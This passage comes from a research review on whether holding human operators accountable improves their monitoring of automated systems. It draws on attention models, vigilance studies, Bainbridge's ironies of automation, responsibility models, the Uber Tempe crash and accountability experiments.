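The two instruments gain 0.24 between them, and the windows must lose the same amount because the software scales the tasks' importance values to add up to 1. The model assumes displacement in its value term, so this calculation can't count as evidence that displacement happens. We also can't use it to predict how many looks would move, because that depends on the weights and the other three terms as well.

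The ratings are also a matter of judgement. An analyst who chose them after seeing where pilots looked could make the model fit almost any result, so its predictions deserve more trust if the analyst set the ratings beforehand.

The model's fits are still good enough to take seriously. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions of where pilots looked and eye-tracking data from a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747.

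Missed events are harder to predict. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, collected 35 flight-simulation studies in which something unusual happened, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway. Pilots missed 50 percent of truly surprising events outside the window, compared with 23 percent of events that were unexpected but followed an earlier failure. They missed 55 percent of surprising events when they had a "highway-in-the-sky" display, which shows the planned route as a path to fly along, and 26 percent without it, as one would expect if a compelling instrument draws pilots' eyes away from the window.

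An extended version of SEEV predicted the miss rates in six conditions with a correlation of 0.72. With only six points, a correlation that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. More impressively, every prediction came within 15 percentage points of the observed rate. However, Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the comparisons partly because these had already shown strong effects. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, a journal version of the work, reports a correlation of 0.73 from 25 of the studies, but this is largely the same test.

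In *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 61 anaesthetists as they put a simulated patient to sleep. Three experts set the model's parameters. The researchers used only expectancy and value, a version that some treat as a standard of optimal scanning. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with where the anaesthetists looked.

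While inserting the breathing tube, the doctors spent more than 90 percent of the time looking at the patient and less than 1 percent looking at the monitoring equipment. During this phase the patient's heart rate dropped suddenly from 74 to 51 beats a minute, and only 13 of the 61 doctors noticed. Yet they were looking roughly where the model predicted. Doctors whose gaze matched the model more closely noticed more of the clinical changes, but the correlation was only about 0.26. An operator can therefore follow an expert's priorities closely and still miss something important. Giving the doctors a reason to watch the monitor might have helped them notice the drop, but it would have taken their eyes off a delicate procedure.

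### Priority and uncertainty at the wheel

SEEV adds expectancy and value, so a display that changes often can attract looks even if it hardly matters. The checking rule multiplies the stakes by the chance of a fault, so a high penalty does little to make operators check a gauge they are sure hasn't changed. If SEEV is right, making operators answer for a gauge should still draw some looks to it, however stable it is.

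Research on everyday tasks offers some support for multiplication. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory in which people look where doing so would most reduce their uncertainty, weighted by the reward at stake. *Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task* applies a similar idea to driving. It divides the job into independent subtasks that compete for the next look according to their importance and the driver's uncertainty about each.

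Brian Sullivan and colleagues tested the theory in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow another car at a set distance while keeping to an exact speed, and the experimenters told them which task to prioritize. In some drives, random disturbances made the car's speed harder to predict. Drivers watched the speedometer more closely in those drives, but only when told to prioritize speed.

An instruction about priorities was enough to change where the drivers looked, which is encouraging for directed accountability. But the result also suggests that an operator who sees no reason to doubt the autopilot may pay little attention to a named metric until something makes its value uncertain. The drivers did not expect to justify their driving to anyone, so the experiment can't show whether accountability would have a stronger effect than instruction.

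### Complacency and competing tasks

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the experiment that researchers most often cite as evidence of complacency. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed malfunctions, which the participants then had to detect themselves.

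*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) recounts that participants who monitored engines by hand detected more than 70 percent of malfunctions. Detection fell substantially when automation took over the monitoring and participants still had two other tasks to do, but not when supervising the automation was their only task. Competition for attention explains this difference better than carelessness caused by automation itself, which should have appeared in both situations.

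The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were much worse at detecting the automation's failures. Under the checking rule, people whose automation kept changing had a reason to keep revising p, while the others could settle on an estimate and stop looking.

Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to this experiment too, because nobody had worked out how often participants should have looked. Later eye-tracking studies did confirm that operators look at the raw information less with automation than when they do the task by hand.

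More recent work shows how easily a demanding manual task can draw attention away from other tasks. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed eye movements from students who tracked a moving target, answered radio messages and monitored four gauges with the help of an aid that was 70 percent reliable. When the target moved faster, the students looked away from it less often. The original analysis had found that they also paid less attention to the gauges under heavier demands. Accountability for the gauges would have to draw their attention away from a target that visibly drifts whenever they look elsewhere.

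### Long watches and motivation

The models so far describe how operators divide their attention, but attention also declines with time. Norman Mackworth began studying this decline systematically during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing more signals as their watches went on, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. In Mackworth's clock test, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and reported its rare double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour.

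Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines. Some think sustained watching is hard work that gradually uses up mental resources. Others blame too little stimulation, which lets the mind drift. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds evidence for both, with some studies showing worse performance under heavy demands and others under light ones. It also notes that the decline doesn't always appear. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe its cause as a central question after more than 75 years of research.

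The effect of accountability may depend on why operators' attention declines during a watch. If they run out of attentional resources, the prospect of an interview may improve their performance at the start without stopping the decline. If they lose interest, that prospect might sustain their attention. Early experiments by Michael Esterman and colleagues supported the first explanation, because rewarding and penalising people throughout a task improved their overall performance but did not reduce the decline.

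The payment scheme may have caused this result, however. When people earn a little for each response, they have less left to gain as the end approaches, so their motivation may fall. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) found in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* that anticipating a reward could reduce the decline. An employer could try something similar by asking operators about a moment chosen at random from the whole watch, so that the last half hour matters as much as the first.

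Motivation can also help people who are already tired. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, participants spent two hours and 20 minutes on a task that required them to respond quickly while ignoring distractions. The experimenters paid them for good performance during one 20-minute period near the start and another near the end. The money made no difference early on, but in the later period it made participants faster and more accurate, and they missed fewer responses. They evidently had capacity they weren't using. The recovery lasted only for a 20-minute period, so the study doesn't show that money could prevent the decline over a whole shift. The task also involved frequent responses, whereas the supervisor of a reliable machine may wait hours for something to happen.

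Operators don't always use all the attention they have, which also complicates the idea of a fixed budget. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies in which people spent between 24 and 60 percent of their time thinking about something other than the task. In one, pilots flying a simulated approach let their minds wander more when higher levels of automation left them with nothing to do, instead of using the time to plan ahead. Skitka's students likewise did no better on the joystick task when the aid saved them from watching the gauges. If an operator's mind is wandering, accountability for navigation could recover some of that attention without taking any from the engine or the fuel. The extra checks may therefore take almost no attention from other tasks on a quiet cruise, but they would probably displace something during a busy approach, when the crew has no attention to spare.

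## The view that accountability without control only moves blame

Holding operators accountable can prevent an accident only if they could have acted differently. If a display hides the fault, or the alarm sounds a fifth of a second before the crash, accountability affects only who takes the blame. Some researchers therefore want employers to change the work before changing the incentives. They accept that people respond to accountability, but think automation often leaves operators with a job nobody could do well.

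### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for this view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them by automating as much as possible. This leaves the operator with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The designer hasn't chosen these tasks to suit people's strengths, and they mostly consist of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

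Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and may not know whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy corrections. The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

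Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has to act on much less information.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's research to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Employers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

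Companies also install computers because they can make some decisions faster and better than people. Bainbridge calls monitoring such decisions "an impossible task". An operator can't check them as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it's unclear why anyone should prefer it when it disagrees with the computer.

The half-hour limit is too strict, since Mackworth's participants still detected many signals after it, and payment can improve the performance of tired people. Some automated decisions are also easy to check, like the wrong instructions in Skitka's flight simulation. The argument about skill is harder to answer, because accountability might lead a pilot to watch the instruments for longer, but in an emergency it can't supply a skill the pilot hasn't practised for years.

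Bainbridge's remedies therefore change the operator's job. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. The process could shut down automatically where stopping it is cheap and simple. Computers could make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Training may cost most in the most reliable systems, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

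### Responsibility without authority

David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, described a related problem, the responsibility–authority double bind. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain that an operator in this position has a role to fulfil but too little authority to control what leads to the outcome. An operator who goes along with the machine answers for its mistakes, but resisting it may be against the rules or may not work.

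Formal authority doesn't always give operators control. The Patriot operators had the authority to veto a launch but only seconds to use it. Douer and Meyer add that a system may be too opaque for its operator to control, or chance may affect the results so much that the operator's actions barely matter. Designers can look for these problems before a system goes into service; otherwise, the problems may emerge only after an accident.

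In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying emergency cooling water because they thought the system had too much water. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

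Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Elish notes that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the crew could have failed.

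These cases show that blame can concentrate on operators, but the operators had some control. Elish accepts that the Air France crew should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. Blame also doesn't always fall on operators. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

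### How much does the operator decide?

To say that someone received too much blame, we need some idea of how much they influenced the outcome. Douer and Meyer estimate this from how well we could predict the operator's actions if we knew only the machine's output. If Y is the machine's output and X is the operator's choice, the operator's share of responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X).

Here H(X) is the entropy of the operator's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once we know the machine's output. For two possible actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It ranges from 0, when the choice is certain, to 1, when both actions are equally likely.

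Suppose a machine classifies half of all engine warnings as real fires and the other half as false alarms, and an operator decides whether to shut the engine down. The operator overrules both kinds of classification equally often, so half the decisions are shutdowns and H(X) is 1. The share then depends only on how often the operator overrules the machine.

| How often the operator overrules the machine | Operator's share of responsibility |
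|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| One time in 100 | 0.08 |
| One time in 10 | 0.47 |
| Half the time | 1 |

The formula measures an operator's influence, not good judgement. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. One who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because the machine's output would still predict every choice. A diligent operator who checked every warning and always found that the machine was right would also score 0, so a low score doesn't prove that an operator wasn't watching.

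Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon system whose operator has the final say over every target. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knew how good the machine was. The operator's share fell below 20 percent if the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and to nearly zero if it was more than three times as good. Giving a person the final say therefore doesn't guarantee that the person has much influence, and neither does requiring human oversight, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems.

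Accountability could raise the operator's share without improving the decisions. In the model, operators rely less on a superior machine if they weigh the possible mistakes very differently from how its designers did. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, a large enough difference raised the operator's share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. An employer who punished one kind of mistake harshly could create such a difference, and operators would overrule the machine more often, including in many cases where it was right.

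People behave somewhat as the model predicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with both the influence people had and the influence they thought they had. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a machine that was much better at it.

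*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. A faulty sensor can report a full container as empty, but 99.975 percent of the alerts are correct.

The operators estimated that, without the sensor, they could tell whether a container was empty about 90 percent of the time. Even if an operator suspects a false alert, the container is still about 99.8 percent likely to be empty. Wrongly flushing a container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless trip to look inside costs 750. The expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. A rational operator always obeys the alert, so the operator's calculated responsibility is zero.

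The researchers then described an incident to five people at the factory. An operator had obeyed a false alert, ruining about 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the incident bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the quality assurance manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker broadly agreed. In another scenario, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay.

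Five answers are only anecdotal evidence, as Douer and colleagues say. The score of zero is also less convincing for the incident than for the average alert. The shift supervisor in the story had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts about four hours. At the factory's prices, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 percent, and a call to the supervisor would probably have raised that chance well above 13 percent. The supervisor who answered the questionnaire similarly said that "fully responsible" was an exaggeration, but that the operator could have done something useful.

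Studies of the public also suggest that observers expect too much of the person in charge. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants divided responsibility among a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer, and blamed drivers even for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants thought a supervisor deserved more punishment for the actions of a supervised AI system than for those of a fully autonomous one. Appointing a supervisor may therefore attract blame to that person whether or not they can supervise the system effectively.

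### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and the automated system, keeping both hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and taking over in an emergency. The driver also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

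According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and the software gave the driver no alert during that second. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

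Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted an emergency braking system, but Uber's design turned it off in self-driving mode. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them.

The driver was supposed to be watching the road, not relying only on the alarm, so this is not a clear case of accountability without control. Camera footage showed the driver looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. A phone in that spot was streaming a television show. The driver looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

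The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The show began streaming before the car reached a public road, so a decline in vigilance during the drive can't fully explain the distraction. But the driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and might have learned from those trips that little would happen.

Under Uber's rules, drivers could be fired for using a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers by reviewing camera footage, fired nine and retrained the rest. But managers reviewed footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that they had ever looked at this driver's recordings, and the driver had received an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Because drivers could expect to escape the severe penalty, the crash is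 poor evidence that accountability can't improve monitoring.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car to record events and given that task to the driver. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the driver and removed a safeguard. After the crash, Uber went back to using two people and told the one in the driver's seat only to watch the road and intervene. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. These changes improved both the work and the evidence for holding drivers accountable, so we can't tell from them which improvement matters more.

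The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. A critic at Visual Expert found this division surprising, given the evidence that people lose vigilance when they monitor automated cars. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company, calling the failures of both the driver and the system "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*.

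Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The driver had real control over the outcome and neglected the job, but Uber had more control over the software, the staffing and the checks on drivers, which fits Elish's argument well.

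### Moving liability to the company

The law can also match liability to control. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence through the way a car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The company behind the feature is responsible for the driving instead. The person is still responsible for matters such as insurance. They must also take over if the car signals them to, and they lose their immunity if they don't do so within the time allowed.

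The Act removes the driver's liability and duty to watch only for features that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Uber's test car would have failed this condition, so the Act wouldn't have protected its driver.

The handover could still cause the trouble Bainbridge described, because someone who has been reading a book has to work out quickly what the traffic is doing. A lot will depend on how much warning the car gives. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government still had to write detailed regulations to put the scheme into effect. In June 2025 it said it aimed to implement the scheme fully in the second half of 2027.

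### The risk of caring less

Removing accountability from an operator who still has to monitor the system could make them less careful. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions. Users may start to feel that the computer made the decision, especially if it usually gives good advice.

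Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a system that helps hospitals judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as a tool for doctors to consult. But overworked staff could come to rely on its recommendations and tell themselves that the computer had decided to end life support. *Rethinking personhood and agency* raises a similar concern, that people may be too quick to pass responsibility to AI systems.

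Skitka's flight simulation offers some support, since students who felt they could off-load responsibility to the aid made more errors. Much of Cummings's other evidence is less direct, including Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70 percent refused when they could see the person, compared with 35 percent when the person was out of sight and contact. This suggests that distance can weaken people's sense of responsibility, but the participants were obeying an experimenter, not monitoring a machine.

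Operators don't always want to hand over responsibility, either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night-shift operators switched to manual control unless managers were present. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, the less capable participants kept more of the decision for themselves than they should have.

Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it. But the NTSB thought that Uber had made testing more dangerous by removing the second person from the car. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the people in the car have different jobs. After the crash, Uber made one person mainly responsible for watching the road and the other mainly responsible for recording events, with watching the road as a secondary duty. A supervisor could therefore still ask each of them about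 a job that was clearly theirs.

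## Does naming a metric move monitoring, and what does it cost the other tasks?

*Accountability and automation bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing directed accountability. The researchers again used a simulated flight with a fallible aid, but this time they varied what participants would have to answer for afterwards.

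### Answering for accuracy, speed or the joystick

The experimenters divided 181 non-pilots into five groups. They told one group that nobody was recording their performance. The other four groups expected an interview in which they would have to justify their performance, and each would answer for something different. Participants could check the aid's messages on a second screen, so the experimenters could examine verification as well as errors.

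| What the group answered for | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline for the other groups |
| Overall performance | Fewer omission and commission errors |
| Accuracy of responses | Fewer omission and commission errors |
| Speed of responses | Less verification than the baseline group |
| Tracking with the joystick | Less verification than the baseline group |

In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Skitka and her co-authors described accountability as pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complicated ways. But in their own study, the two groups who expected to answer for speed or for tracking took in less information about the aid than people who didn't expect to answer for anything. An employer who makes operators accountable for the wrong thing can therefore end up with worse monitoring than one who doesn't hold them accountable at all.

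The interview gave the speed group a reason to skip verification, because every check worsens the speed metric. In the earlier version of the task, the aid announced 94 events and gave wrong instructions for six of them. If a check takes two seconds, checking every announcement takes 188 seconds and catches six errors. A person judged on accuracy gains up to six correct responses from this, while a person judged on speed only responds two seconds later each time.

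Tracking competes with verification differently. Checking the aid doesn't directly lower a tracking score, but the target keeps moving while the participant looks elsewhere. Both the economists' model and the attention models predict this displacement, and it appeared in a task where the neglected work was catching the aid's mistakes.

The group held accountable for overall performance also made fewer errors, although nobody had told its members to concentrate on accuracy. This complicates the case for naming a narrow metric. If the group's tracking and speed held up as well, its members must have had attention to spare. Accountability for overall performance might then be safer, because it gives operators no reason to neglect any part of the work. But an overall score can hide rare failures, as it did in the earlier version of the task.

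The experiment also did not test whether accountability can move effort from one monitored instrument to another, which is the case that matters most to an employer. Accountability for tracking drew effort away from monitoring, but tracking was the only separate subtask for which anyone was held accountable. The other two metrics, speed and accuracy, are qualities of all the responses. No one had to answer for one gauge but not the others, or for the map but not the gauges.

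### Was it the interview or the goal?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, raised the more basic objection that each accountable group had both an interview to prepare for and a specific goal to pursue. People told to "be accurate" may check more carefully even if no one will question them. If so, an employer could get the same result with a clear instruction and save the cost of the interviews.

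They also pointed out a problem with the baseline group, which was told that its performance would leave no trace. Most people at work don't believe this about their own performance, so the group may make less effort than ordinary operators would. Comparing accountability with something close to permission to slack off would then make it look more useful than it is.

This second criticism weakens only half of the result. If the baseline group checked unusually little, the benefit to the accuracy and overall groups is probably an overestimate. But the speed and tracking groups checked even less, so a low baseline can't explain their neglect. If anything, it makes the displacement look smaller than it was. The differences among the four accountable groups don't depend on the baseline either, but specific goals could explain them, so the first criticism still applies.

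Other research gives some reason to take the baseline problem seriously. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares ten studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the ten used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts work unlike their usual jobs. The remaining three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. All four studies without bias also used experts on tasks that suited them. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review the machine's advice caused much of the bias. Experts also know more about the subject, so the comparison can't separate motive from knowledge. Still, accountability may mostly give students and crowd workers a motive that people with real jobs already have.

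Telling people to verify an automated aid's instructions has not worked well by itself. Skitka's 1998 report to NASA includes a second experiment on the simulated flight, with 96 crews of one or two students. The experimenters told some crews that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They told a third group that it must verify, and also taught it what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to prevent them.

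| Training | Average commission errors, of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told they must verify, and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about the errors made a reliable difference. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which had no detectable effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. With about 32 crews for each kind of training, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the word "must". But if simply naming the desired behaviour were as powerful as it must be for the goal-setting objection to hold, the improvement would probably have been clearer.

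*Check the box!*, a 2023 study of personnel selection, found something similar outside the cockpit. Participants chose job applicants using a system whose dashboard let them inspect the data behind its recommendations. A control group received general information, a second group was warned that the system could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. On the first task, the group warned about errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one of the detailed views and clicked 22 times there. The responsible group spent 55 seconds and clicked about 15 times, not much more than the control group's 48 seconds and 12 clicks.

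The people who knew about errors also spent 121 seconds on the main view at that level of the dashboard, compared with 234 for the control group. They seem to have shifted effort to the details as well as increasing it overall, though the times varied enormously from person to person. The people told they were responsible had no interview to prepare for, so the study doesn't show that accountability fails. It does cast doubt on whether a sentence about responsibility in a manual or on a login screen will get anyone to check more.

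Some of the earlier evidence for accountability is weaker than it looks because it compares people by how accountable they felt. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that students and professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation in simulated flying tasks were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) summarised the research similarly in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. But conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, and in the pilot study, Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect of the accountability they imposed. The five-group experiment is better evidence because the experimenters assigned what each group was accountable for.

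### Accountability with a very unreliable aid

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 students to identify targets in a simulated combat task, with advice from an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

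The result fits the rule that operators check when the expected loss from a missed fault outweighs the effort of looking. The worse aid gives wrong advice 40 times in 100 and the better aid 20, so checking the worse aid is twice as likely to catch a mistake. Any penalty for following bad advice therefore adds twice as much to the expected loss from not checking it. This suggests that accountability would help most with less reliable aids and least with the highly reliable automation that operators usually supervise in real systems.

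If the students had to choose only between friend and enemy, an aid that was right 60 percent of the time was also not much better than a coin toss. A sensible person could learn to ignore it, which takes less sustained effort than watching for the one failure in a thousand. The groups were small too, with 13 students each if the students were divided evenly among the combinations of aid and accountability. Finding no difference among the accountable students therefore doesn't prove that accountability removed it completely.

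Shah and Bliss varied whether people were accountable, but not what they were accountable for. Their experiment therefore supports the general claim that accountable people are harder to mislead, though it can't show whether they neglected something else to achieve this.

### What accountable players gave their computer partner

Wilkins's experiment does measure a loss. The journal article *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports the experiment, and Wilkins's thesis gives the details. Each participant ran a simulated hospital alongside one run by a computer partner. Some patients needed a doctor and a nurse for 45 seconds, and others needed a surgeon and a nurse for 60 seconds. Each hospital earned one point for every patient it treated.

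Participants could lend staff to the partner, which shared about as generously as they did. The pace changed every four minutes, so that one was busy while the other was quiet. A participant who lent staff at quiet times could help the partner without losing much, and might get help back when patients piled up.

Half the participants read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards "to justify your strategies". The slide did not mention sharing or which score mattered. The experimenter told the other half that a broken hard drive had made data collection impossible, and left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make the story convincing. Everyone then played for 16 minutes with no authority figure in the room. The results below come from 20 people in each group.

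| Average per participant | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Staff shared with the partner | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Participant's own score | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Partner's score | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Joint score | 137.55 | 135.8 |

Accountable participants treated three fewer patients of their own, while their partner treated nearly five more. The joint score rose by 1.75 patients, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a change ranging from a loss of about two patients to a gain of about five.

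The experiment tested 11 measures, which raises the odds that at least one would differ by chance. The differences in sharing and in the participant's own score remain significant after a strict correction for this (p values of 0.002 and 0.003, against a threshold of about 0.0045). The difference in the partner's score does not, although it would be odd for the partner to receive so many more staff and not benefit.

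Wilkins concludes that accountable people engaged more with the system as a whole and were willing to put their partner's needs ahead of their own. That may be right, but less flattering explanations are possible. Players preparing for an interview may have decided that generosity would be easy to defend, much as people in Tetlock's experiments shifted their opinions towards those of their audience. Accountable players might also have acted more slowly because they were thinking harder, which would lower their own scores. Wilkins acknowledges this possibility but didn't analyse speed.

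On the questionnaires, the accountable group reported about the same workload as the others. They rated their effort at 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.4 for the group that wasn't accountable. They also felt slightly less prepared to justify their actions, but neither difference was reliable. They seem to have redistributed a similar amount of effort rather than tried harder at everything, and they did so without anyone naming a metric. Employers who don't name a metric should therefore expect operators to guess what the interviewer wants and shift their effort accordingly.

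Nobody in this game had to catch an automation error, so the game provides little evidence about monitoring. The broken hard drive story also creates the same problem as the unrecorded baseline in the five-group experiment. The accountable players may have differed from the others because they expected an interview, or just because they thought their results counted.

### Changing priorities without an interview

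If accountability directs attention mainly by giving people a clear goal, then changing their priorities should shift their attention even when they have nobody to answer to. Multitasking studies test this fairly directly, and the results depend on how the experimenter sets the priority.

Zabala (2020), in *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking*, describes a 2017 experiment in which Robert Gutzwiller and Danielle Sitzman had participants manage four tasks at once and told them either to prioritise one or to treat them all equally. The instructions changed neither how people switched between tasks nor how long they spent on each, which later work called "priority neglect". Zabala tracked participants' eyes in a similar set of tasks and found that difficulty influenced switching but priority did not, though priority may have affected how long people stayed with a task.

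One reason may be that people dislike switching tasks. A 2015 analysis of earlier studies, which Zabala cites, found that people preferred staying with their current task to switching by about three to two. An operator absorbed in one task may not switch to another even when they know it matters more.

In the driving experiment by Brian Sullivan and colleagues, drivers who were told that speed was the priority did look at the speedometer more when their speed became unpredictable. But they had only two main tasks, while Gutzwiller and Sitzman's participants had four and were close to overload, when people might be expected to turn to whatever demands attention next.

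Numerical targets seem to work better than words. In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) contrast the recent failures with a 1982 experiment by Daniel Gopher and colleagues. Gopher's participants received continuous feedback on their tracking and saw a line marking their target level. The experimenters successfully changed participants' priorities by asking them to give tracking a priority of 30, 50 or 70 percent. Sato and colleagues suspect that people told only to "prioritise tracking" can't adjust their effort properly because they can't tell whether they are doing enough.

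They based their own experiment on this idea. Forty students tracked a target, managed fuel and watched four gauges with the help of an aid that was 70 percent reliable. Each student's error target was based on their tracking error in practice. A student who had averaged 40 units of error, with a standard deviation of 10, would aim for 30 if tracking was the priority, or 50 if it was not. Harder tracking reduced students' trust in the aid's performance under the relaxed target but not under the strict one.

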